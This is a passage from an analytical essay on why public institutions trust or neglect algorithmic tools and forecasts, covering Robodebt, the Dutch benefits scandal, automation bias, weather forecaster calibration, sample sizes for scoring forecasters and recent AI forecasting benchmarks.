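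A family picked at random would have faced the same demand if officials had treated it in the same way. The model therefore helps to explain which families suffered, but the severity of their suffering was largely due to the law, officials and courts, and a more accurate model would not have changed that.

The scandal brought down the Dutch government in January 2021. Three years later, the data protection authority warned that "very little has changed" in how agencies used algorithms, according to Dutch News (*Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data*, 2024). In May 2026, a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling, the NL Times reported.

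### Savings, speed and weak opposition

Robodebt was attractive because it saved labour. Compliance officers had previously reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious discrepancies a year, contacting recipients and, if necessary, employers. The new scheme sent that many letters in a week. It could do this because recipients now had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes in payslips five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

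Ministers also wanted Robodebt's savings, which were already in the budget, so abandoning the scheme would have left a gap. This may be why it survived nearly three years of heavy criticism, whereas Oregon and California gave up their child-welfare tools. Political pressure is less well documented in Michigan, though the state passed laws restricting eligibility for unemployment benefits two years before it introduced MiDAS.

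By the earlier formula for blame, officials who are blamed nine times as much for missing an overpayment as for making a false accusation will send a demand whenever they think the person is more than 10% likely to owe money. People on benefits could often do little to increase the blame officials faced for a false accusation. Many could not afford a lawyer, some never received the letter, and Robodebt's notices did not explain how the software had calculated the debt.

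Agencies could also mistake their errors for successes. If someone paid a debt they did not owe, the department recorded the payment as a recovered overpayment. As with a needless detention in a bail case, the department's records did not show the mistake unless the person managed to challenge it.

### Whether officials trusted the output

At least some senior Australian officials seem to have found Robodebt convenient without trusting it. They removed the name of its method, averaging, from a Cabinet submission, which people who believe in a method do not usually need to do. In 2018 a law firm, Clayton Utz, sent the Department of Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. The department paid the bill but never had the opinion finalised. The Royal Commission concluded that the head of the Department of Human Services had stopped the consultancy PwC from delivering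 a critical report.

Others were more sincere. Two of the officials who developed the idea said they thought averaging was acceptable because the department had always used it. The department had used it before, but rarely, and usually with the recipient's agreement or other evidence that the income was steady. Michael Keenan, who became the responsible minister in December 2017, relied on the Ombudsman's report and on his department's assurances that the scheme was legally sound. This fits the legitimacy view, since his confidence rested on approval by an apparently independent authority. Porter's argument that officials adopt numbers under outside pressure fits less well, because here the pressure was to save money and the calculation was hard to defend in public.

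If the record view is right, trust in an unproven tool should fade as errors appear. Robodebt is a poor test of this, because many of those in charge avoided learning about the errors or did not want to act on them. It shows that an agency can rely heavily on a tool for years without trusting it much, if other people suffer the consequences of its mistakes. In Michigan, there is too little evidence of what officials believed to tell whether they relied on the tool because they trusted it or because it was convenient.

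### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, may have contributed to all three scandals. But it can explain little of what happened in the automated stages of Robodebt and MiDAS, because the software often acted without an official checking its output, as managers had decided in advance.

A tendency to trust algorithms over people could matter more where an official reviews each case, as in the Netherlands. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) tested for this tendency in three Dutch experiments, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, people followed advice more readily if it matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a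 human expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because the benefits scandal had recently made them wary.

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) similarly found in *'Just like I thought'* that Dutch police officers tended to follow AI recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgment, and that explaining the recommendations did not increase the officers' trust. The officers did not defer blindly, but their selectiveness would give little protection against a model whose recommendations match an official's prejudices.

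Neither result shows that officials check machine advice well. Someone who accepted every recommendation from both people and computers would show no automation bias in the first study. Field evidence is also mixed, since Allegheny County's call screeners were better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high.

### The strike on Minab

Automation bias is also one suspected cause of a mistaken strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school on 28 February 2026, killing at least 123 children. The US military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which analyses satellite images, drone footage and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

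Officials involved in an internal Pentagon review of a strike on an Iranian school blamed outdated intelligence and satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI, Bloomberg reported (cited in Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, September 2026, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*). The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November (Newsweek, November 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether officers accepted a recommendation they should have questioned, or whether the target file was so out of date that even a careful human review would have failed.

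US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). A second system could catch outdated information if it draws on newer images, but not if it relies on the same old file. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that the US military's early use of AI in Somalia had reduced harm to civilians.

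## Whether frequent, checkable feedback explains trust

The National Hurricane Center could check its new model's forecasts within days, while Michigan's unemployment agency saw only some of its software's mistakes. This contrast suggests a more exact version of the record view, in which an institution comes to trust an accurate forecasting tool when outcomes arrive often and soon, cannot be disputed, and do not depend on the decision taken.

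With few outcomes, officials can't tell whether a tool is accurate or lucky. If outcomes take years, the officials who saw the forecast may have left, and the developers may have replaced the tool. When people can argue about what happened, they can explain away a wrong forecast. And if the decision affects the outcome, as when a judge jails a defendant, nobody may ever learn whether the prediction was right.

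If trust requires frequent, checkable feedback, officials will not trust tools that lack it, and if such feedback is enough to produce trust, they will trust any accurate tool that has it.

### When experience makes people skilled

The hypothesis draws on research into human skill. Kahneman spent much of his career studying the errors of intuition, while Klein studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure without comparing options. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they report that they expected to disagree but mostly did not. They concluded that a professional's intuition deserves trust only if the environment offers reliable cues to what will happen and the professional has had long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

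Nurses in neonatal intensive care could recognise dangerous infections before blood tests detected them. Kahneman and Klein put share prices and long-term political events at the other extreme, where experts have almost no valid cues for making predictions.

Feedback can also be misleading when the person making a prediction helps make it come true. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues but did not wash his hands, so he infected them and his predictions came true. A child-welfare agency faces a milder version of this problem if its involvement makes a child's removal from home more likely.

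In *Competence in experts* (1992), Shanteau argued that researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts because they had studied different kinds of task. According to Kahneman and Klein, his review found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and grain inspectors, but poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors fell into both groups because they were good at some parts of their work and bad at others. The Canadian analysts' well-calibrated forecasts suggest that intelligence analysts may also belong in both groups.

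### Weather forecasters' probabilities

Weather forecasters are the best-known example of experts whose confidence matches their accuracy. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer for Western Australia, published the results of 1,951 predictions he had graded by confidence. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reports that he was right 98.5% of the time when almost certain, 93.8% when normally confident and 78.7% when doubtful.

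The US Weather Bureau collected rain forecasts from across the country for a year from April 1967. Lichtenstein and colleagues present a sample of more than 16,800 forecasts for each of three forecast periods. The stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of three percentage points in the first period and five in the third. Most people do far worse on other tasks. When researchers asked people for ranges that should have contained the true answer 98% of the time, 20–50% of the true answers fell outside them.

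In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from official and experimental programmes that forecasters could give reliable probabilities. Murphy attributed the Weather Bureau's good results partly to the forecasters' growing experience with probabilities.

An experiment from 1958 gives more direct evidence that feedback helps. Adams and Adams, whose work Lichtenstein and colleagues review, asked people whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, and how confident they were. After each session, the researchers showed 14 of them how often they had been right at each level of confidence. By the fifth day, the mismatch between confidence and accuracy had shrunk by an average of 48% in this group, but grown by 36% among six people who did not get feedback.

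Forecasters' skill may not extend to questions they seldom answer. In *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, Winkler and Murphy (1975) asked 14 forecasters in St Louis for several kinds of rain probability on 257 occasions. Their usual forecasts, of the average chance of rain at any one point, were quite reliable. But their forecasts of the chance of rain somewhere in the area were much too low. They may have lacked practice at this second task, though it is also harder to work out.

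Weather forecasters also do well for reasons other than feedback. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) found that accuracy varied much more between forecasting tasks than between forecasters, and that a task's predictability was an excellent guide to how accurate its forecasts were. The forecasters in that study did about as well as a simple statistical formula.

### From a forecaster's skill to an institution's trust

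An official who uses a forecast doesn't need the forecaster's skill, so in that respect trusting a tool is easier than becoming an expert.

An institution learns from a forecast's errors only if someone records forecasts before the outcomes are known and scores them against an alternative, such as the analysts' usual judgment. The scores then have to reach the officials who decide whether to use the tool, and those officials have to understand them and be free to act on them. Their successors have to know the track record too. The forecasts also have to answer a question that matters to the decision, or officials will have little use for them, however good their record.

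People can also receive clear feedback without losing confidence in their judgment. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. He learned from the training school's statistics that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as sure that he understood each candidate.

### How many forecasts it takes

Even officials who pay attention need many outcomes to tell a good forecaster from a slightly worse one. If both answer the same questions, the number needed is roughly

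n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

Here d is the true difference between the two forecasters' average Brier scores, and s is the standard deviation of the difference on individual questions. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so two equally good forecasters would appear to differ only one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test detects a real difference four times out of five.

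If d is 0.02 and s is 0.15, the answer is 7.84 × 0.0225 / 0.0004, or about 440 independent questions. Collecting that many would take about 15 months with daily forecasts, but 22 years at 20 questions a year.

A difference of 0.02 can reflect a substantial difference in skill. Suppose some events each have a true chance of 50%, and one forecaster says 50% while another says 64%. When an event happens, the second forecaster's score is better than the first's by 0.12, and when it does not, it is worse by 0.16. The second forecaster loses by only 0.02 on average, despite being off by 14 percentage points every time, so luck affects the scores on any single question far more than skill does.

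After 20 such questions, the worse forecaster would be ahead more than a quarter of the time. After 100, the test would detect the difference only about 27% of the time. *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* reports a similar result from simulations with a different scoring rule. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, the difference in scores was statistically significant less than half the time.

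These figures assume that the questions are independent, but real questions seldom are. Suppose an agency asks five questions about each war. A forecaster who is too hopeful about a ceasefire will tend to do worse on all five questions about that war. If the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the number of questions required rises by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3, or 2.2. The agency then needs about 970 questions, which would take nearly 50 years at 20 a year. At that correlation, even 100 questions about one war provide only about as much information as three independent ones.

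Daily weather is correlated too, because a warm spell lasts for days. If the correlation between one day's score difference and the next is 0.3 and fades steadily after that, the wait grows from 15 months to about 27. A national weather service can shorten it by also scoring forecasts for distant cities, where the weather is less closely related.

Large differences are much easier to detect. With the same standard deviation, detecting a difference of 0.06 takes only 49 questions. The Good Judgment Project's best method beat the analysts' classified market by 0.08. Even if that score was two-sided, the difference would be 0.04 on the scale used here, and detecting it would take about 110 independent questions. The comparison used 139. A shortage of data is therefore unlikely to explain why the agencies failed to use crowd forecasts.

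### Five settings compared

The table rates five settings on the four conditions.

| Setting | Do outcomes arrive often? | Do they arrive soon? | Are they beyond dispute? | Are they independent of the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Yes, daily | Yes, within days | Mostly | Yes |
| Bail | Yes, in busy courts | Partly, over weeks or months | Missed court dates mostly, crimes much less | No, jailed defendants have no outcome to check |
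| Child welfare | Yes for removals, rarely for the gravest harm | No, up to two years | Removals yes, harm often not | No, the agency's actions affect removals |
| Geopolitical forecasts | Partly, about 100 questions a year in the tournaments | Partly, about three months on average | Mostly, if the wording is precise | Mostly for volunteers, less so if governments act on the forecast |
| One-off strategic decisions | No | Often not for years | Seldom | No, nobody sees the result of the other choice |

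Even checking whether it rained requires a rule, and the National Weather Service counts at least 0.01 inches at the official gauge. When researchers checked forecasts from Hartford, Connecticut, the calibration they found depended on whether smaller traces counted as rain. Winkler and Murphy cite a survey of almost 700 forecasters in which only 40.1% preferred the official definition of a rain probability, while 35.6% preferred the chance of rain anywhere in the area. The service can still fix its rule in advance, and few people have a reason to contest it afterwards, but no similar rule can settle whether a child suffered at home without anyone noticing.

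Officials' decisions affect the damage that weather causes, though not the weather itself. A forecast of how many people a hurricane will kill may prove wrong because an evacuation succeeded. Similarly, an intelligence agency's warning of an attack may prove wrong because the government acted on it and prevented the attack.

The table fits the contrast between weather and bail well enough, but it does not explain the order of the other settings. Crowd forecasts meet the conditions better than child-welfare scores do, yet Allegheny County's workers relied on their scores to some extent, while analysts hardly ever cited the crowd forecasts. The county showed workers a score for every relevant report and set a default for the highest scores, whereas no rule required analysts to look at a crowd forecast.

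### Cases that do not fit

The tournaments produced hundreds of scored forecasts, but their methods still went largely unused. It is partly true that the scores never reached most analysts, but using this to defend the hypothesis adds a further condition, that someone must deliver the feedback. Missing feedback also doesn't explain why some officials thought a more accurate probability would not help them decide.

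The distrust seen in the algorithm aversion experiments is harder to attribute to poor feedback, because the participants received the feedback themselves. Outcomes came quickly, nobody had reason to dispute them, and the participants' choices did not affect them. Yet seeing the model outperform people did not make participants more willing to bet on it, so good feedback is not sufficient for trust.

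Frequent, checkable feedback isn't necessary for trust either. At least one Australian minister seems to have trusted Robodebt because of official assurances, although the scheme had no sound record of accuracy. People in the experiments also trusted an "algorithm" before seeing any results.

The governors who acted before the 1993 Superstorm are a less clear exception, since they may have trusted the forecast of a rare storm because they trusted everyday forecasts. This can be risky, because a good record on routine questions does not guarantee one on rare events. Kahneman and Klein point out that weather forecasters predict rain and temperature better than hail.

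Feedback seems to affect whether trust is deserved more than whether it exists. Regular scoring lets hurricane forecasters rely on one machine-learned model's intensity forecasts and not on another's. Officials who cannot check a tool can trust a bad one as easily as a good one. A randomised trial can also show whether a tool improves decisions, as the Colorado trial did in part.

### What else sets weather apart

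Weather forecasting differs from the other settings in its feedback, but also in how little political conflict everyday forecasts attract. Forecasters and emergency managers broadly want people to be safe without needless disruption, whereas a defendant and a prosecutor want different things from a bail score. Few people object in principle to a snow forecast, but many object to a score used to send investigators to poor families. Officials may still blame each other after an emergency, as they did in Valencia.

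However, forecasters' incentives do not always favour accuracy. In 1951, eight forecasters in Salt Lake City gave probabilities of rain that were mostly too high. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that this may have been a natural form of hedging, because people complain less about carrying an umbrella on a dry day than about getting wet without one. Incentives can therefore explain part of how forecasters with excellent feedback behaved.

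The weather is also fairly predictable a few days ahead. Larrick and Feiler note in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience gives accurate feedback only when the task is predictable. If the outcome depends mostly on chance, people learn very little from a prompt result.

Feedback also makes the tools better. Meteorologists used failures such as the 1979 snowstorm to improve their models, so officials may rely on weather forecasts because the forecasts are useful, without knowing much about the forecasts' scores. Feedback would then still help explain trust, but through the people who build the models rather than the officials who use them.

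Comparing the five settings can't separate these explanations, because weather forecasting has the advantage on nearly all of them. A better test would keep the tool and the rules the same and vary only the feedback officials receive. A state could, for example, send a randomly chosen half of its judges a quarterly report comparing a bail tool's predictions with the outcomes for released defendants. If those judges then followed accurate recommendations more often than the other judges, the feedback would be the likely reason. The state would also need to check whether the judges' decisions had improved.

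### Making up for slow or missing feedback

When the important outcome is years away, forecasters can answer related questions whose outcomes will be known sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes an attempt to do this for threats to humanity, such as nuclear war and pandemics. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts for the tournament. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known, including some on renewable energy and progress in AI. On those 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. According to *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the organisers also wanted to know whether people's short-term accuracy was related to their long-term forecasts.

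If the standard deviation is again 0.15, a comparison on 38 questions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the groups only if that difference is at least about 0.07. Adding forecasters would not solve this, because they would all answer the same 38 questions. The tie is therefore weak evidence that the groups were equally skilled.

Success on short-term questions may also create false confidence. Kahneman cites intelligence analysts and finance professionals, who may get plenty of encouraging feedback on short-term tasks but only late and ambiguous feedback on long-term ones. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) acknowledge that forecasting tournaments poorly suit existential risks, because feedback is slow and good short-term substitutes are hard to find.

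An agency can check hundreds of outcomes at once by running a new risk score on old files that its developers did not use to build it, then comparing the predictions with what happened. This works best if the families, laws and local services have not changed much since. The test cannot fill in missing outcomes, so it does not solve the selective labels problem.

Past cases are less reliable for testing forecasters who may already know what happened, including AI language models trained on later news. Even a model that has not seen the answer may guess it from the question. If someone asks who will succeed a minister by June, the minister has probably left or is about to leave.

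The choice of questions can also distort the result. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a company that shuts down. Few later articles mention it, so someone writing questions from those articles will seldom ask about its future, although a forecaster at the time might well have been asked. In one set, at least 3.8% of the questions were about events that had already been settled, so they required no forecasting. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) covers how to measure leaks of later information into these tests and adjust the scores. Testers can avoid the problem by using questions whose answers nobody yet knows, but then they have to wait for the answers.

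In a random audit, staff examine a random sample of cases by hand, whatever the tool recommends, so the audit can cover cases that nobody would otherwise check. A small sample is enough to expose a very bad tool. If half of a system's fraud accusations are false, staff who check ten at random have only about one chance in a thousand of finding no mistakes. If they check 59 and find none, the agency can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the accusations are false. Either audit takes far less work than the 440 questions needed to tell two similar forecasters apart.

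An audit helps only if someone acts on it. Australia's Department of Human Services, for example, went ahead with Robodebt despite the results of its own early check.

Audits are also harder to justify when the only way to learn the outcome is to change how officials treat someone. To check a child-welfare score properly, an agency might have to investigate some low-scoring families at random, which would burden people it had no particular reason to suspect. To check a bail tool, a court would have to release some defendants it would otherwise jail, though it could limit this to borderline cases, where either decision is defensible. If it released 50 such defendants and ten missed court, the estimated no-show rate would be 20%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. That would be precise enough to show that a tool predicting 50% was badly wrong, but not to choose between tools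 predicting 15% and 25%.

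## What the cases imply for advice from advanced AI

An AI system can answer hundreds of forecasting questions in a day, so it can build up a track record much faster than a panel of people. By late 2026, the best systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions whose answers became known within months. Officials might still neglect good advice from AI, since intelligence analysts hardly ever cited crowd forecasts that also had an impressive record. The earlier cases support only part of this reasoning.

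### The record so far

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores AI systems on two kinds of questions. Software generates half of them from data such as share prices and conflict records, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In October 2025 superforecasters were still ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 (where lower is better) against 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best language model tested in *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger. The trend at the time pointed to parity in November 2026, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by the forecasting site Metaculus.

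AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters a few months earlier than expected. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several language models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability.

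ForecastBench's index gives 100 to a perfect forecaster and 50 to someone who always answers 50%. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) quotes scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people. Someone who gave a 68.9% chance to each of several events that all happened would also score 68.9. Superforecasters and the best AI systems are therefore both a long way from perfect.

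Metaculus makes a more direct comparison by giving a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best AI "bots" the same new questions. The table shows the bots' scores against the professionals, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Zero would be a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
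| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). But four of the ten professionals outscored every bot, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, far worse than the team of the ten best bots. An agency that bought an AI forecaster without checking its scores could end up with a poor one.

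In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, as the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports. Two months earlier, Metaculus users had given this a 15% chance. The Cup has only about fifty questions, so the winner needs luck as well as skill.

### Old human forecasts and market prices

ForecastBench last collected superforecasters' answers in July 2024, when 39 of them answered one set of questions, largely working alone. AI systems now answer different questions, so the institute has to estimate statistically how the superforecasters would have done on them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that superforecasters normally work in teams and update their forecasts. The company has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasts, but the objection is reasonable, since teamwork improved accuracy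 in the tournaments.

The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that its estimate becomes less reliable over time, and it announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment replied that an estimate from another single round would become less reliable in the same way. The company also pointed to the professionals' large lead at Metaculus, but the 2026 tournaments there were near-ties. Since everyone in those tournaments answers the same questions at about the same time, their results are better evidence of parity than ForecastBench's ranking.

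A second objection is that forecasters see the market's price on the questions ForecastBench takes from prediction markets, so a system could score well by repeating it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 sets of forecasts with the prices shown. It found that 442 were significantly worse than the price and, after correcting for the number of tests, none was demonstrably better. Repeating the price would have scored about 70.9 on the index, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system.

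The superforecasters had seen the prices too, so this doesn't undermine the claim of parity. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, and Dominus thinks their results should be considered separately because others had singled them out beforehand. Considered that way, both probably improved on the price a little.

The finding matters more to an official deciding what to buy. If a busy market exists, the official can look up the price for free. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system did no better than the market at predicting American interest-rate decisions and, according to its explanations, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Most questions that governments care about have no market. ForecastBench's basic models scored only 51.5 on market questions when they were not given a price, barely above the score for always answering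 50%. But those models could not search the news, so the score is weak evidence about systems that can.

AI systems have also done well on questions where they had no market price to copy. Seventeen entries ranked above the superforecasters by July on an early leaderboard for questions generated from data. These questions suit software that can quickly look up long series of figures, but they are very different from the unusual political situations officials most want help with.

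These results bear on the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's prediction that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, especially humans who work in teams and have simple automated tools. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes this prediction in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026). They argue that much of the error in such forecasts comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove, and that skilled people are already near the limit. For example, if a candidate truly has a 60% chance of winning an election, even a perfect forecaster can expect a Brier score of 0.24.

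Kapoor and Narayanan's argument implies that AI systems would match human forecasters, which fits the record so far. This doesn't confirm the argument, because a system that was going to surpass human forecasters would also match them at some point. Alexander expects to know within about two years whether the scores level off. Officials don't need to wait for the answer, since a forecaster that only matched the best people would still be more accurate than most of the advice governments now get.

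### AI in the intelligence agencies

So far, governments have described using AI mainly to sort information and write. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced that the agency would add AI "coworkers" to its analytic platforms. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that they would help to draft key judgments, edit text and check drafts against the agency's standards, but would not do the analysts' thinking. Ellis expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. The CIA had run more than 300 AI projects the year before and had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says no human was involved in writing that report.

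Ellis stressed that humans would keep making the important decisions, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. But a key judgment in an intelligence report is often a forecast, such as "the government will probably survive the year". An analyst who begins with a machine's draft may never form a separate opinion. Nobody could then measure how much the analyst relied on the machine, because there would be no earlier judgment to compare with the draft.

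Documented cases of officials acting on an AI system's numerical forecasts are much harder to find. The plan that Defense One describes does not mention scoring the AI's judgments against what later happened. If the agency doesn't score them, it could come to rely on AI drafts every day and still have no record of how accurate they have been.

### The argument from past neglect

The case for expecting neglect can be set out in three steps:

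1. Officials underused tools that were more accurate than they were.
2. The causes of that neglect will persist.
3. Officials will therefore underuse good advice from advanced AI.

The cases of the bail judges and the intelligence analysts support the claim about past neglect. But hurricane forecasters started using DeepMind's model within months, and Colorado's child-welfare teams, which often departed from their risk score, probably did better than the score alone would have. A low rate of agreement with a tool therefore shows neglect only if it is clear that following the tool more closely would have served the official's legitimate aims.

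The causes of neglect related to blame and careers will probably persist, and they may have grown stronger in American intelligence. Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that analysts are learning from firings and withdrawn security clearances that only silence keeps their jobs safe. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that its director had ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 intelligence products he considered politically biased. An analyst worried about being fired might avoid an AI forecast that contradicts the president, or might welcome it as something else to blame, and either choice would have little to do with the forecast's accuracy.

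Even a willing analyst needs to get the forecast to someone who can use it. Banco and Landay (2026) report in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* that intelligence sharing across the federal government and with Congress has slowed and at times stopped.

Disputes about who should supply the advice will also continue. Earlier in 2026, the AI company Anthropic refused to lift restrictions on using its tools for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to phase the tools out, according to Defense One. The dispute was about who controls the tools rather than how accurate they are, so the legitimacy view explains it better than the record view.

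### What AI could change

Advanced AI may remove some of the other reasons officials neglect forecasts. Officials complained that crowd forecasts gave them a number without an explanation, and answered questions other people had chosen. An AI forecaster can answer an official's own question, explain its answer and consider alternatives. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) argues that decision-makers need to know why something is likely and what would make it less so, and that assembling human forecasters to explore every option is usually too slow and expensive. De Neufville works with Preseen, which sells AI forecasts, and so has a stake in this argument.

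Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It took five minutes and $8 in credits to produce an estimate of 7%, with its reasons and 212 sources. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Hiring a team of superforecasters for such a question could take weeks and cost thousands of dollars. The three estimates are close, but AI systems often draw on the same underlying models and news, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who have researched a question separately.

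An AI adviser can also take in facts that a risk score ignores. A judge can't enter into the PSA that a defendant was carrying a gun, but an official can tell a language model about a secret offer from a foreign minister, if the rules allow it. This weakens the discretion view's argument that officials have information the tool lacks. It weakens the argument about goals less, because although an official can state a goal and ask for advice that serves it, they may not want to put some goals in writing, such as avoiding embarrassment before an election.

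Explanations may not increase trust as much as their supporters hope. They made no difference to the Dutch police officers' trust, for example. Harford warns that experts and language models "share a talent for plausible self-justification". He also thinks that producing a forecast is part of its value, because a planning exercise makes experts and decision-makers think through the possibilities together. An official who receives a finished answer in five minutes misses that shared thinking.

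Governments' past neglect of forecasts is therefore weak evidence that they will neglect advice from advanced AI. Some of that neglect arose because officials didn't know how accurate the forecasts were and wanted something more useful than a probability, and AI could help with both. The evidence would be convincing if blame and conflicting goals explained nearly all of the neglect.

### Alexander's hopes and his own refusal

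Alexander gives reasons to expect that people will listen to AI forecasters. When a human forecaster gives a candidate an 11% chance, people often object that nobody could know that so precisely, but he thinks they will accept the same figure from a machine. A well-known AI product is also easier to explain to a sceptical boss than a group of strangers called superforecasters. Over many years, a series of very good calls might get people used to relying on AI judgment, much as some very bad calls by experts damaged trust in expertise. This is close to the record view, but it depends more on memorable successes than on average scores. DeepMind's model had a success of this kind with Hurricane Melissa.

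His pessimistic case is that governments already pursue policies that hardly any honest expert supports, so one more expert opinion may change nothing, even from a machine. He also sees intelligent people repeat claims online that they could quickly disprove by asking an AI, sometimes one they are building.

Alexander then describes doing something similar. He asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty slowing AI development, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave a probability of 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. People who share his concerns had recently put much of their money and energy into such a treaty. He did not accept the forecasts because he thought the question was too different from those on which the systems had a good record, and he admitted that this was "a bad look".

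He had some grounds for this. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it has since done so. But the treaty depends on diplomacy as well as AI progress, and the forecasters' record on AI is weak evidence of whether they also underestimate diplomats.

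Almost any official could say that an unwelcome forecast is outside the system's competence. Sometimes this will be true, just as some defendants do have the equivalent of Meehl's broken leg. An agency could guard against convenient exceptions by listing, before anyone sees a forecast, the topics on which it will give the system less weight.

Alexander could also have accepted the 1–2% estimate and kept supporting the treaty. If a campaign could raise the chance from 2% to 4%, and the treaty would prevent a great enough harm, the campaign would be worth the money. But he had not asked the systems how much a campaign would change the probability.

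### From short-term questions to strategy

Strategic advice is mostly about the effects of possible decisions. A government considering sanctions wants to know what will happen if it imposes them and if it doesn't. Few of the forecasting questions scored so far are of this kind. In Metaculus's spring tournament, for example, all 297 scored questions were about events whose outcomes were settled between January and May 2026.

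AI systems have been less accurate on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, than on ordinary ones. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found a significant gap when it tested this in about 2025. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions but would improve gradually.

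Even an accurate conditional forecast can be bad advice. Suppose half of all border disputes are dangerous and half are calm. Peacekeepers reduce the risk of war from 40% to 30% in a dangerous dispute, and from 4% to 3% in a calm one. Governments send them to 90% of the dangerous disputes but only 10% of the calm ones. War then follows about 27% of disputes with peacekeepers and 8% of those without. A system that reported those two figures would be perfectly calibrated, but a minister might conclude that peacekeepers cause wars, even though they cut the risk by a quarter in both kinds of dispute.

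To give useful advice, the system has to compare similar disputes with and without peacekeepers. One approach is to forecast outcomes for many combinations of circumstances, changing only the decision. This would be tedious for people to do by hand, but it requires little computation. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something like this, but no studies showing how well it works.

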